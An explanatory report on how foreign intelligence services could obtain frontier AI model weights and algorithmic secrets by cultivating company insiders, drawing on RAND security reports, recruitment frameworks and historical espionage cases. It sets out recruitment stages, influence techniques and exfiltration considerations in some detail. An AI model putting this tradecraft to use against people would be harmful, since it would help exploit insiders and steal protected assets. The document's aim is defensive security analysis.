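# Recruitment of AI company insiders through personal relationships, and the security of model weights

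## Model weights, insiders and the stages of a recruitment

Intelligence services have long obtained secrets by becoming the friends, lovers or professional patrons of people with access. They developed this method against ministries, embassies and armed forces, but it isn't specific to governments, and the companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) now hold secrets that states want. Can a foreign service obtain a frontier model by befriending someone who works on it?

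What an insider has to do depends on what the service wants. A trained model is a very large computer file, while the knowledge of how to build a better one is often brief enough to say aloud. An insider can pass that knowledge to a friend over dinner, perhaps without realising it. To hand over the model, the insider has to copy the file or let somebody else in to copy it.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

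A model's weights are the numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model's answers improve. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, devoted its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them because they are the product of everything spent on making a model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief avoids these costs but needs hardware to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture (how its layers of calculation fit together), which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer cannot monitor or restrict what the thief does with the copy.

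In 2024 RAND estimated that storing a frontier model took terabytes, and it expected that figure to grow. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026. Developers commonly store each parameter in one or two bytes, so the weights of a model that size take up one to two terabytes. A portable drive from an electronics shop can hold that much, but sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, which gives a company some chance of noticing.

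The company cannot lock the weights away, because it uses them all day. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. Researchers, engineers and administrators work in all of these. Most of them can do their jobs through software that lets them query or adjust the model without reading out the file, so a company may have many people who use a model but few who could copy it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted authorised access cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

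Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and design know-how behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights. It includes new architectures, training recipes, ways of cleaning data, techniques that improve a model after its main training run, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper or better to run, but excludes anything already public. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while other secrets take only a few sentences. Size is a poor guide to value. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which modern language models rest, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowing which approaches failed is also worth something, and people can pass that on without a file.

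Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, ready to run, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief later builds. The method helps only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, and the advantage lasts only until a rival discovers the same thing or something better comes along. That advantage can still be considerable. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A service that is short of chips therefore has reason to want the methods.

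Methods are also much harder to contain. A company can keep its weights on a limited set of servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on them, including people who have since left. An intelligence service that works through friendship can get methods more easily than weights, because stealing weights requires more of the friend and leaves more traces.

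### Kinds of insider

In the broad sense, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and executives. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) uses the word only for people who exploit, or intend to exploit, their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In the broad sense, nearly everyone at an AI company is an insider and almost none of them is a threat, which matters when a company starts to monitor them.

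A recruited insider already has access when an outside party persuades, deceives or coerces them into helping. A volunteer decides to steal or spy before anyone has approached them. An infiltrator takes the job in order to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an expensive form of infiltration, in which an intelligence service trains its own people for years and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive posts. In a cheaper form, foreign workers obtain remote jobs at American companies, often under stolen identities, while accomplices in the United States supply computers or network connections that hide the workers' location. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads counterintelligence at the FBI, described this method in a video that the law firm Steptoe summarised in 2026.

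Employees can also leak information without knowing it. In elicitation, someone draws information out of them in ordinary conversation without their noticing the purpose. For example, an engineer standing by a poster at a conference might explain to an interested stranger why the team gave up on a certain approach. AI researchers are vulnerable to this because their field values open discussion and they do not always know which details their employer considers secret.

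A background check before hiring might catch an infiltrator, but it can't detect a recruitment that happens four years later. Personal relationships matter most for the recruited insider and the unwitting leaker. An unwitting leaker can become a recruited insider, because someone who has already let something slip to a new friend has a reason to keep quiet about the friendship.

NPSA says that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as organisations improve their physical and information security. If that is right, a company that hardens only its servers should expect more attempts to recruit its staff.

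### The stages of a recruitment

Public accounts of how intelligence services recruit mostly describe the same sequence. Randy Burkett's 2013 article *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists six steps: spotting a person who could supply what the service needs, assessing their access and motives, developing a relationship (also called cultivation), recruiting, training and handling, and finally passing the person on to another officer or ending contact. The handler is the officer or intermediary who directs the person once they have agreed.

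Lena, an invented engineer, works on the systems that run a company's models for its customers. Her name is on a conference programme and her professional profile lists her projects, so *spotting* her requires no contact. At the conference, a man called Daniel, who says he advises investors, asks good questions about her talk. Over a group dinner, he learns that she thinks her manager took the credit for her best work. This is the *assessment* stage, though to Lena he just seems friendly.

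*Cultivation* takes months. Daniel sends her articles, meets her for coffee when he is in town, helps her brother with a job application, and finds her a small paid commission to review published research. Rozhavsky describes real approaches that follow this pattern, in which a supposed consulting client asks for something innocuous, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and later wants proprietary information. Eventually Daniel asks for something Lena knows she should not share. By then she probably suspects the friendship is not quite what it seemed. If she agrees, he has *recruited* her, and *handling* begins, with further requests, rewards and reassurance.

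Until that request, Lena has done nothing wrong and Daniel has done only what a real adviser to investors would do. Most people who behave like Daniel are what they say they are. The request itself can also be hard to recognise. Burkett reproduces guidance from the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, which told its officers to sound people out with half-suggestions and leave themselves a way out in case of refusal. A target who says no may never be sure that anyone made an approach, and has little to report.

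Cultivation has always taken an officer's time, which has limited how many engineers a service could court at once. That limit may be weakening. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, argues that AI can carry on hundreds of cultivation conversations at once, leaving officers free for the judgements and relationships that need a human being. The paper proposes how intelligence work could change and is not evidence of how often anyone does this. Rozhavsky says that foreign services already use AI-generated personas and online consulting firms to approach Americans, though Steptoe's summary gives no figures.

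### Why people agree: MICE and RASCLS

The traditional acronym for recruits' motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Money covers debts and ambitions as well as greed. Ideology covers people who believe in the other side's cause or have stopped believing in their own. Coercion means blackmail and other threats. Ego includes vanity, the wish for excitement and, above all, grievance, such as that of an officer who missed a promotion and wants recognition.

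Burkett argues that MICE explains the first step better than the years that may follow it, and that it leads officers to see the people they recruit as bundles of weaknesses. MICE also accounts poorly for romance. Burkett places the honey trap, which is cultivation or blackmail through a romantic or sexual relationship, under coercion, where the service catches someone in an affair and threatens exposure. But a person may also help a lover out of love, and MICE has no category for that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closer to this second case when they describe seduction as the pursuit of long-term romantic or sexual relationships that bring information and continuing access.

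A relationship changes how each of the four motives works.

- **Money.** A friend knows about the debts, and can make a payment look like a consulting fee. Friendship also protects the arrangement from becoming a bare transaction, which matters because, in Burkett's view, a committed agent who comes to feel like hired help is less use. The Soviet handler of the CIA's Aldrich Ames, who had meant to sell secrets only once, drew out far more by professing concern for Ames's safety.
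- **Ideology.** Plenty of people hold strong views and never act on them. Someone who shares the views, and who offers an occasion to do something about them, can close that gap.
- **Coercion.** Intimacy produces the material for blackmail. Yet people under threat tend to be resentful and to do just enough to avoid punishment, and Burkett reports that CIA training actively discourages the method. The wish to keep a friend may hold a person longer than fear does.
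- **Ego.** This motive needs another person more than the others do, since a grievance wants a listener. Lena's resentment of her manager was of no use to anyone until Daniel took an interest in it.

Burkett would replace MICE with RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. The six principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to comply. *Reciprocation* is the urge to repay a favour, and can work even when the favour is imaginary. Cialdini tells of a Boy Scout who tried to sell him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, as if giving way, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he doesn't like chocolate. *Commitment and consistency* is the urge to act in line with what one has already done or said. A person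 who has handed over something trivial, such as an internal telephone directory, therefore finds it easier to hand over something important.

*Liking* bears most directly on friendship. Burkett describes an officer who moves from associate to friend, then to sounding board and confidant, until the other person believes the officer may be the only one who really understands them. The remaining principles matter more around the moment of decision. *Authority* makes a request seem to come from someone with standing, *scarcity* makes the chance seem fleeting, and *social proof* reassures the person that others have done the same.

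Although Burkett presents RASCLS as a replacement for MICE, the two explain different things. MICE covers what a person stands to gain or avoid, and RASCLS covers how someone else moves them towards it. Lena might act out of wounded pride and still need the favours, the small first steps and the companionship before she did anything. An employer relying on MICE alone could focus on staff with debts or grudges, but Burkett argues that the principles of influence make it possible to recruit people beyond those identified using MICE. If so, a clean record is less reassuring to an employer.

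The research Burkett relies on deals largely with everyday compliance, where agreeing means giving up a dollar or an afternoon. A person who spies can lose their career, family and liberty. Burkett uses training lore and a few famous cases to argue that the findings also apply to spying, but does not test this on recruits.

### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can likely stop attackers at the matching OC level. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale separately to weights and to algorithmic secrets, so a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic secrets at level 2.

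| Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders, who have fewer resources but far better access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
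| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND places insiders in OC3, alongside criminal syndicates, which fits a disgruntled engineer acting alone better than it fits a recruited insider. Its definition of OC4 includes people experienced in human intelligence gathering, which is Daniel's profession. An engineer working with a foreign service has its money, planning and technical help as well as her own access. A company at SL3 has therefore prepared for Lena acting alone, but not necessarily for Lena working with Daniel.

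## Historical cases of recruitment through romance, friendship and professional contact

The friendship between Daniel and Lena is simpler than most real recruitments. Seven real cases, which began between 1954 and 2022, differ in how the recruiter made contact, how long he took and what he asked for first. Most of the evidence comes from criminal trials, where people have reasons to misrepresent their motives. Herbstritt (2017), in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*, analysed the trial papers of about 500 West Germans charged in the 1990s with spying for East Germany. The defendants tried to make a good impression, and the prosecutors often described their motives less favourably. Memoirs are even weaker evidence because nobody cross-examines their authors.

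### East German "Romeos" and the secretaries of Bonn

The Hauptverwaltung A (HV A), the foreign intelligence service of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (Stasi), ran the best-known programme of recruitment by romance. Markus Wolf led the HV A for about 35 years. Its officers took an interest in secretaries at the West German chancellery, ministries and federal police, because secretaries had access to a lot of information and stayed on when their bosses left.

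The Stasi Mediathek's *Schulungsmaterial mit "ausgewählten Erkenntnissen" über die "Berufsgruppe der Sekretärinnen"*, an archive entry on HV A training material from 1987, describes how recruiters known as Romeos targeted secretaries. Most were East German citizens with intelligence training who posed as West Germans. They looked for women whom the service considered isolated and unstable, and courted them patiently. Some pretended to be in love, held out the prospect of marriage or even staged a wedding. Many also lied about whom they worked for. Some secretaries believed to the end that they were helping British intelligence, a Danish journalist or a private company. Recruiters admitted to working for the HV A only when they thought the admission would succeed.

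West German counterintelligence unmasked 58 secretaries as spies between 1949 and 1987. Some of these women may have spied for money or out of conviction, and others will have escaped notice, so the number of Romeos' victims could be higher or lower. Still, 58 is few beside the roughly 12,000 West Germans who, by Herbstritt's figures, worked for the Stasi over forty years. The romances got far more attention than their share of the spying would suggest. The West German government made a warning film in which an anonymous secretary told her story, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy* reported.

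Gabriele Gast worked at the headquarters of the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Popular accounts count her among the women Wolf's service recruited through a lover. The HV A reached her before she had the BND job. Werner Großmann, who later succeeded Wolf, says in a memoir passage reprinted by the publisher Eulenspiegel that he took part in the first contact in 1968, then in her recruitment, and then in getting her into the BND as a source under the cover name Gisela. Wolf kept personal responsibility for her, and the case was still running in 1984. After reunification, a court in Munich sent her to prison. The HV A destroyed nearly all of its archive in the first half of 1990, so historians can check little of Großmann's account against the files.

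East German intelligence recruited Rainer Rupp without any romance, over a meal while he was a student. He later took a job at NATO headquarters in Brussels, and for more than a decade he carried secret documents home, photographed them and passed them on, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994) report on his 12-year sentence. Like Gast, he had a relationship with the service before he had access to secrets, so an employer that watched only for approaches to its existing staff would have missed them both.

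Margarete Höke had been a secretary in the West German president's office since 1959 and had served five presidents when police arrested her in August 1985. Her lover had worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, so she was not one of Wolf's successes, though West German officials took her contact for an East German agent at the time of her arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Presidential Secretary Admits She Was a Spy*. She fell in love with him after he befriended her in 1968 under the name Franz Becker. She said at her trial that she had grown up feeling unloved and was single and lonely when they met, according to the Associated Press' *Secretary Who Spied for Soviets Gets Eight Yrs* (1987).

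Höke spied for 15 years. She copied papers on NATO manoeuvres and disagreements within the alliance, using devices such as a miniature camera inside a lipstick. The court also found that she had passed on exchanges between President Reagan and Chancellor Kohl. Love may explain why she began, but it does not easily explain why she continued for twelve years after the affair ended in 1973. In the summer of 1985 she was still travelling to Copenhagen to collect 4,100 marks, about $1,470, from a contact. Her payments came to some $18,000, or roughly $1,200 a year, besides jewellery and foreign holidays. The court sentenced her to eight years.

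Gabriele Albin worked at an embassy, and her lover, a Stasi "Romeo" agent, tricked her into stealing documents. She later depended on another contact, whom she knew as Vera, to pass them on. According to The Independent's *Woman who spied for love pays price*, files from Stasi headquarters established her guilt, and the East Germans who had deceived her helped to convict her. The judge found that she had done the country no serious damage and gave her a suspended sentence, but the fine and costs came to a quarter of a million marks.

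### A Marine in Moscow

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree was one of 23 Marines guarding the American embassy in Moscow in the mid-1980s. In ClearanceJobs' *The Honeytrap That Ensnared One Marine in a Sexpionage Case* (2022), a former embassy employee who knew him remembers him as a quiet man in his early twenties. Marine guards had strict orders not to form relationships with local people, but Lonetree began one with Violetta Seina, a Soviet citizen who worked at the embassy.

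Accounts differ on how they met. RealClearHistory's *How a Seduced Marine Betrayed His Country* (2014) says they met at the Marine Corps Ball in November 1985. *United States v. Lonetree*, the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's ruling on his first appeal, places their first meeting in a Moscow subway station and puts the word "chance" in quotation marks. Seina then introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer named Aleksey Yefimov. According to RealClearHistory, Sasha asked him to become a "friend of the Soviet Union", which committed him to nothing specific.

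Lonetree identified covert American intelligence officers to the Soviets by name, address and photograph. He also gave them floor plans and office assignments for the embassies in Moscow and in Vienna, where the Marines posted him next. On 14 December 1986, at a Christmas party in Vienna, he approached a man he knew to be an American intelligence officer and told him about his Soviet contacts. If the date in the ball story is right, the affair had lasted about thirteen months. A court-martial sentenced him to 30 years, and he served nine.

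Lonetree's lawyers argued that he had acted out of love for Seina and had hoped to outwit the KGB by finding out what it wanted. The appeal judges thought the evidence of his earlier opinions rebutted this. Before he met Seina, he had repeatedly told a Marine roommate that he wished he had been a KGB agent. The prosecution also produced a school notebook with a swastika on the cover. The notebook seems weak evidence of his motives six years later, but the remarks to the roommate are harder to dismiss. The judges inferred that the KGB had recognised that he was ready for this kind of approach. They were also unimpressed by his confession, which came only when the Soviets were pressing him for more information and wanted him in Moscow for training.

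Prosecutors' most famous allegation against Lonetree, that he had led Soviet agents on a tour of the embassy, is false. They dropped it, and investigators later became convinced that the tour had never happened, according to *Lonetree, US Marine Convicted of Spying Appeals*, a 1991 news report. The report also says he admitted supplying information for cash, so affection was not his only motive.

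### A correspondent on a dating site

David Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel in his early sixties, worked as an Air Force civilian at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. *‘My Secret Informant Love’* (2025) reports that he held a top-secret clearance from August 2021 to April 2022 and attended briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. From about February to April 2022, he exchanged messages on a foreign dating site with someone he believed was a Ukrainian woman.

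The correspondent flattered Slater while asking him for information. Task & Purpose quotes messages that called him "my secret informant love" and "secret agent". Slater passed on information from the briefings, some of which the Justice Department alleged was classified "secret". The FBI arrested him in March 2024. He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in July 2025, prosecutors dropped the other two counts, and a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and a $25,000 fine, according to Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025).

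Task & Purpose calls this a "honeypot" operation, and it may have been, but the Justice Department described the correspondent only as "someone claiming to be a foreigner". The correspondent could have been an intelligence officer, a fraudster or a real woman with an interest in the war. It took this person about three months to get secrets from a man who had handled them throughout his career.

### Blackmail in Moscow

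John Vassall's recruiters used threats. Vassall went to Moscow in March 1954, aged 29, as a clerk to the naval attaché at the British embassy. He was gay when sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall* (Dunton, 2019), a lecture at Britain's National Archives, draws heavily on his 1975 autobiography, in which he says he was lonely at first. A Polish member of the embassy staff called Mikhailsky, who worked for Soviet intelligence, found him tickets for concerts and plays, took him to restaurants and introduced him to a circle of charming Russian men. After one dinner in a private room, someone photographed him on a divan with several undressed men.

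Nothing happened for some months. In March 1955, by Dunton's chronology, Vassall went to a flat with a Soviet officer and found KGB men waiting in the next room. They questioned him for hours, showed him the photographs, and threatened to send them to the embassy, the press and his family. They also threatened him with a Soviet trial. He refused to sign a confession.

At first they asked for a conversation every three weeks. They wanted to know which colleagues he liked and disliked, and they listened with apparent sympathy when he talked about being gay. In the summer they began to press for documents, and after about eight months of persuasion he gave in. Just before Christmas they gave him a cigarette box full of roubles, which he says he was afraid to refuse.

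Vassall expected his troubles to end with his posting, but the KGB had already arranged his first meeting in London, and he went. By then he was working in the office of the Director of Naval Intelligence. He later moved to a junior minister's private office, where he had less to pass on, which annoyed his handler, and then to the military branch of the Admiralty. According to The Independent's *Secrets revealed of gay 'honey trap' that made spy of Vassall*, he handed over papers that included details of British torpedoes and anti-submarine devices, and the KGB paid him between £500 and £700 a year. His salary was about £700. Police arrested him in September 1962 after a tip that probably came from the KGB defector Anatoli Golitsyn. He served ten years of an eighteen-year sentence.

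Vassall's account of the dinner changed over time. In his 1962 statement to the police, he blamed "very strong brandy". In his autobiography, he says somebody suggested to him in 1963 that the wine must have been drugged. Both versions include the photographs and the threats, but the claim about the wine is less reliable.

When MI5, the British security service, interviewed Vassall in prison in 1971, he still greatly admired one of his former controllers and greatly valued having been "understood" by him, according to The National Archives' *Spies, social climbers and suspicious stories from the files of MI5*. The men who had blackmailed him had also become "paternal", in Dunton's word. The judge who sentenced Vassall thought one compelling reason for the spying was "pure, selfish greed". Dunton is more sympathetic and stresses the KGB officers' skill and Vassall's relief at confessing, but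 neither view accounts for his lasting admiration for his controller.

### A lecture in Nanjing

Yanjun Xu's case comes closest to the problem an AI company faces, because he was seeking technical know-how. Xu was an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, whose job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited engineers and managers from Western aviation companies to give talks in China. He generally chose people with connections to China, and he paid their travel costs and a fee. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, names targets at Honeywell, Safran, Boeing and GE Aviation, among others.

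The GE target was an engineer who specialised in composite fan blades for jet engines. In March 2017, a man who claimed to run the international exchange office of an aeronautics university in Nanjing invited him over LinkedIn to give a presentation there. The engineer agreed to do so in May, when he was already planning to visit his family. He warned his hosts that an agreement with GE restricted what he could say, but he did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he downloaded five of the company's export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission.

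He had not yet met Xu, and the relationship so far consisted of messages about a talk. In Nanjing, his host introduced Xu under a false name as an official of a provincial science association and paid the engineer $3,500 for the trip and the presentation. A few days after the engineer flew home, Xu told him he was welcome to come back.

The engineer never gave a second lecture. The FBI looked into his trip and interviewed him in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. Under FBI direction, he told Xu he would be travelling to Europe for work. Xu agreed to meet him there, asked him to bring his work laptop and told him to copy its files onto a portable drive first. Xu said the files the engineer had already provided contained "pretty good stuff". Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 as he arrived for the meeting with blank memory cards, an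 empty hard drive and $7,000 in cash. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The trial judge estimated that Xu had intended to cause GE a loss of about $50 million, cautiously assuming that a Chinese engine would take one per cent of the market for one year. Xu is known to have spent $3,500 on this engineer. The later messages don't show how far the engineer would have gone, because by then he was following a script. The download is evidence that he was willing to break the rules on his own account, and the laptop is evidence that Xu would have pressed for more.

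Chinese aviation specialists also helped Xu. They met him before each visit to learn which technology he was after, talked to the foreign guest during the visit, and afterwards judged how useful the information was and what to request next. James Olson, a retired CIA counterintelligence chief, told the jury that intelligence services everywhere recruit by the same step-by-step process, much as Burkett describes it. The MSS supplemented that process with specialists who could discuss fan blades with the guest.

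### A consultancy on LinkedIn

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean academic, was himself recruited by Chinese intelligence officers, who approached him while he was at the National University of Singapore, where he wrote about China's overseas infrastructure programme. He had begun working for them by 2015. The South China Morning Post's *Singaporean Yeo Jun Wei pleads guilty in US* reported that he told an American court he had known perfectly well who he was working for.

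The Americans Yeo went on to recruit did not clearly know who they were working for. In 2018 he set up a sham consulting company under the name of a well-known American firm and advertised for staff. According to the FBI, as quoted by Law & Crime, 90 per cent of the résumés came from military and government employees with security clearances. Yeo passed the interesting ones to his Chinese contact. He also searched for people directly on LinkedIn, and ClearanceJobs' *Chinese Intel Addicted to LinkedIn* (2020) describes how LinkedIn's recommendations gave him new targets.

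Yeo first asked for ordinary consulting work, a written report for a fee. He said the reports were for clients in Asia, but he sent them to the Chinese government. He picked out people he regarded as "vulnerable". People who answered the advertisement described their own access in their résumés, which spared him much of the work of finding targets. American agents arrested Yeo in November 2019 when he flew into the United States. He pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power and was later sentenced to 14 months in prison.

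### Love, fear, money and flattery

| Target | Work | What drew the target in | Whom the target meant to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gast | Foreign intelligence service | A lover, by popular accounts | East German intelligence |
| Höke | President's secretary | Love | Her lover; unclear when she learned his employer |
| Lonetree | Embassy guard | Love, admiration for the KGB | The KGB, or so the court found |
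| Slater | Military command staff | Flattery and affection | A Ukrainian woman |
| Vassall | Naval clerk | Blackmail | Nobody at first; he knew it was the KGB |
| GE engineer | Fan-blade design | An honour and a trip home | A Chinese university |
| Yeo's recruits | Military and government staff | Fees for reports | A consultancy's Asian clients |

These people often kept spying for different reasons than the ones that drew them in. Höke's love affair ended, but the payments continued. Vassall began out of fear, which money and something like devotion later replaced, at least partly. HV A officers expected such changes. Klaus Rösler, an HV A colonel whose 1972 dissertation Herbstritt examines, wrote that a recruit's motives could start to shift soon after the first agreement. Most recruits then had doubts, and the officer often had to repeat part or all of the recruitment. To keep a recruit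 for years, Rösler recommended that the handler build a relationship of trust and dependence and maintain it through personal conversations and regular payments.

On this account, friendship matters as much after recruitment as before it, which also helps explain why Vassall's blackmailers turned sympathetic. The KGB used blackmail to get its first meetings with him, but its officers did not rely on blackmail alone over seven years. Stasi guidelines warned that a person who works under threat has no reason to be loyal and may be especially open to an offer from the other side. Burkett reports a similar objection from CIA training.

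Flattery took the least time. Slater's correspondent flattered him by treating their romance as a spy story. The GE engineer, who had always wanted academic recognition, was invited to speak. He came from a poor village, where he was the only one of his generation to go to college, and he told a reporter that he "felt honored to be invited", according to a press feature that News Sniffer archived. Speaking invitations are normal in a technical career and most are genuine, so they make a better opening than a romance. The target can accept one openly and has no reason to wonder why a stranger is interested.

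### Whether the target knew

Vassall and Lonetree knew they were dealing with Soviet intelligence, but Slater, Yeo's recruits, the engineer and some of the Bonn secretaries thought they were dealing with someone else. A person who would never knowingly help the MSS may write a report for a consultancy without realizing that the MSS is behind it. Loyalty to a country or employer offers little protection against a recruiter who does not seem to threaten either.

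Targets who didn't know who would receive their information could still be at fault. Slater had held a security clearance and knew not to share classified briefings on a dating site. The engineer told his Nanjing hosts about his obligations to GE and then took the files anyway. Either man could have stopped by following a rule he already knew, even if he knew nothing about espionage. Yeo's recruits are harder to judge, because a report can contain nothing secret and the first one may well have been harmless.

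### Who could reach technical staff

Xu's was the only one of the seven cases aimed at people who design things. The targets in the others were secretaries, a clerk, a guard and officials. Technical staff have spied for other reasons, as several scientists at Los Alamos did for the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but the services in these cases made little use of romance to get technical knowledge.

One explanation is that someone can copy a valuable secret document without understanding it. Höke did not need to be an expert on NATO to photograph a NATO paper, so the KGB could choose a target for her access and loneliness. To acquire know-how, however, the MSS needed an engineer to explain fan blades and other engineers to judge the explanation. A lecture gives both sides a respectable reason to discuss technical details.

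If that is right, an intelligence service would pursue an AI company's two kinds of secret differently. Model weights resemble Höke's documents in that anyone who can copy them is useful, whether or not they could have trained the model, so an administrator or contractor might be a better target than a famous researcher. Algorithmic secrets resemble the know-how behind the fan blades, and a service that wants them has reason to invite a researcher to a seminar and put a well-informed colleague in the audience. This is an inference from a handful of cases, and a patient service could also court a researcher romantically. But a company that thinks of the threat only in terms of the Romeo cases is likely to miss approaches made through professional contact.

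### The cases nobody hears about

Only cases that were exposed can be studied, and luck played a large part in exposing these. The defector Golitsyn probably gave Vassall away, and Lonetree confessed. The evidence against Albin came from East German files after that state had ceased to exist. If Golitsyn had stayed in Moscow and East Germany had survived, Vassall and Albin might have finished their careers undetected.

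Governments do not always want to publicise espionage cases. When the head of MI5 told Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, that he had caught Vassall, Macmillan was displeased and said that a gamekeeper who shoots a fox buries it out of sight. He correctly predicted a public trial, an inquiry and a row in the press. A company that discovers a thief among its engineers may well want to avoid publicity too, because it has customers and investors to think about.

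Failed approaches are even harder to find. Xu's service invited numerous experts and Yeo received many résumés, but there is no count of the people who ignored the message, grew suspicious, or took the fee and handed over nothing of value. Without that number, nobody can say whether a LinkedIn approach works one time in five or one time in five thousand. The romance cases have the same gap, because the secretaries who turned their suitors down got less attention.

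East Germany is a rare case where historians can estimate how many spies went undetected, and they can do so only because the state collapsed. By Herbstritt's figures, about 3,000 West Germans were working for the Stasi at the end of the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times, West German authorities arrested 29 suspected spies in 1984, 18 in 1985 and 43 in 1986, some of whom worked for other countries. They therefore caught about one in a hundred in an average year. Many of the 3,000 were minor informers whom nobody was trying very hard to find, so important spies may have been more likely to be caught. The services that write to engineers today have not opened their files, so outsiders cannot make the same estimate for them.

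## What datasets of caught spies show about recruitment and motive

Seven cases can show how a recruitment unfolds, but finding out whether intelligence services recruit most of their spies or mainly wait for volunteers takes a large number of cases, sorted by the same rules. Writers on insiders often use three collections, which count quite different things.

The most detailed dataset comes from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in PERSEREC's database. It is the fourth report in a series that began in 1992 with 117 people. The database includes people convicted of spying or attempting to spy, as well as those who defected, killed themselves or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if the evidence of espionage was clear. Coders worked mainly from press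 reports, biographies and published case histories. Herbig divides the 209 by when their espionage began, with 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) describes a later, narrower PERSEREC collection, which covers Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017.

The British collection is the 2013 Insider Data Collection Study by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). NPSA, which has since replaced CPNI, still quotes the study in its guidance. The study includes insider acts other than spying and draws on cases in Britain and overseas, according to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*.

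The third is a list of Chinese espionage against the United States by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It has 224 entries, which the Lithuanian research centre EESC dates to between 2000 and 2023. CSIS counts incidents, so an entry may cover one engineer or a hacking campaign against dozens of companies. The list leaves out most smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Some cases appear twice. Yanjun Xu, who courted the GE engineer, has one entry for 2018 and another for his conviction in 2021, and the hacking of 23 gas pipeline companies appears under both 2012 and 2013. CSIS calls the list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like".

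### Volunteers, recruits and infiltrators

| Collection | What it counts | Acted on their own initiative | Recruited by somebody else | Took the job in order to offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig | 209 American citizens who began spying between 1947 and 2015 | 58% | 42% | Not counted separately |
| CPNI study, quoted by NPSA | Insider acts of many kinds, British and foreign | 76% | 18% at most | 6% |
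| CSIS | 224 incidents of Chinese espionage since 2000 | Not counted separately | Not counted separately; 10% involved non-Chinese actors, usually recruited Americans | Not counted separately |

Herbig could classify 207 of the 209 people, of whom 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. The recruits' share fell from 49 per cent in the earliest group to 36 per cent in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, and then rose to 41 per cent. The 18 per cent in the British row is what remains after subtracting the two published figures from 100, so it is the highest the recruits' share could be, assuming that CPNI put each case in only one category.

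Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), which draws on a large American collection that includes offences other than espionage, also gives a low figure. It covers roughly 1,100 people and reports that outsiders recruited or induced 14 per cent of them. The mix of offences helps explain the gap between 14 and 42 per cent, because an employee can embezzle money alone, but a spy needs someone who wants the information, and that person may well make the first approach.

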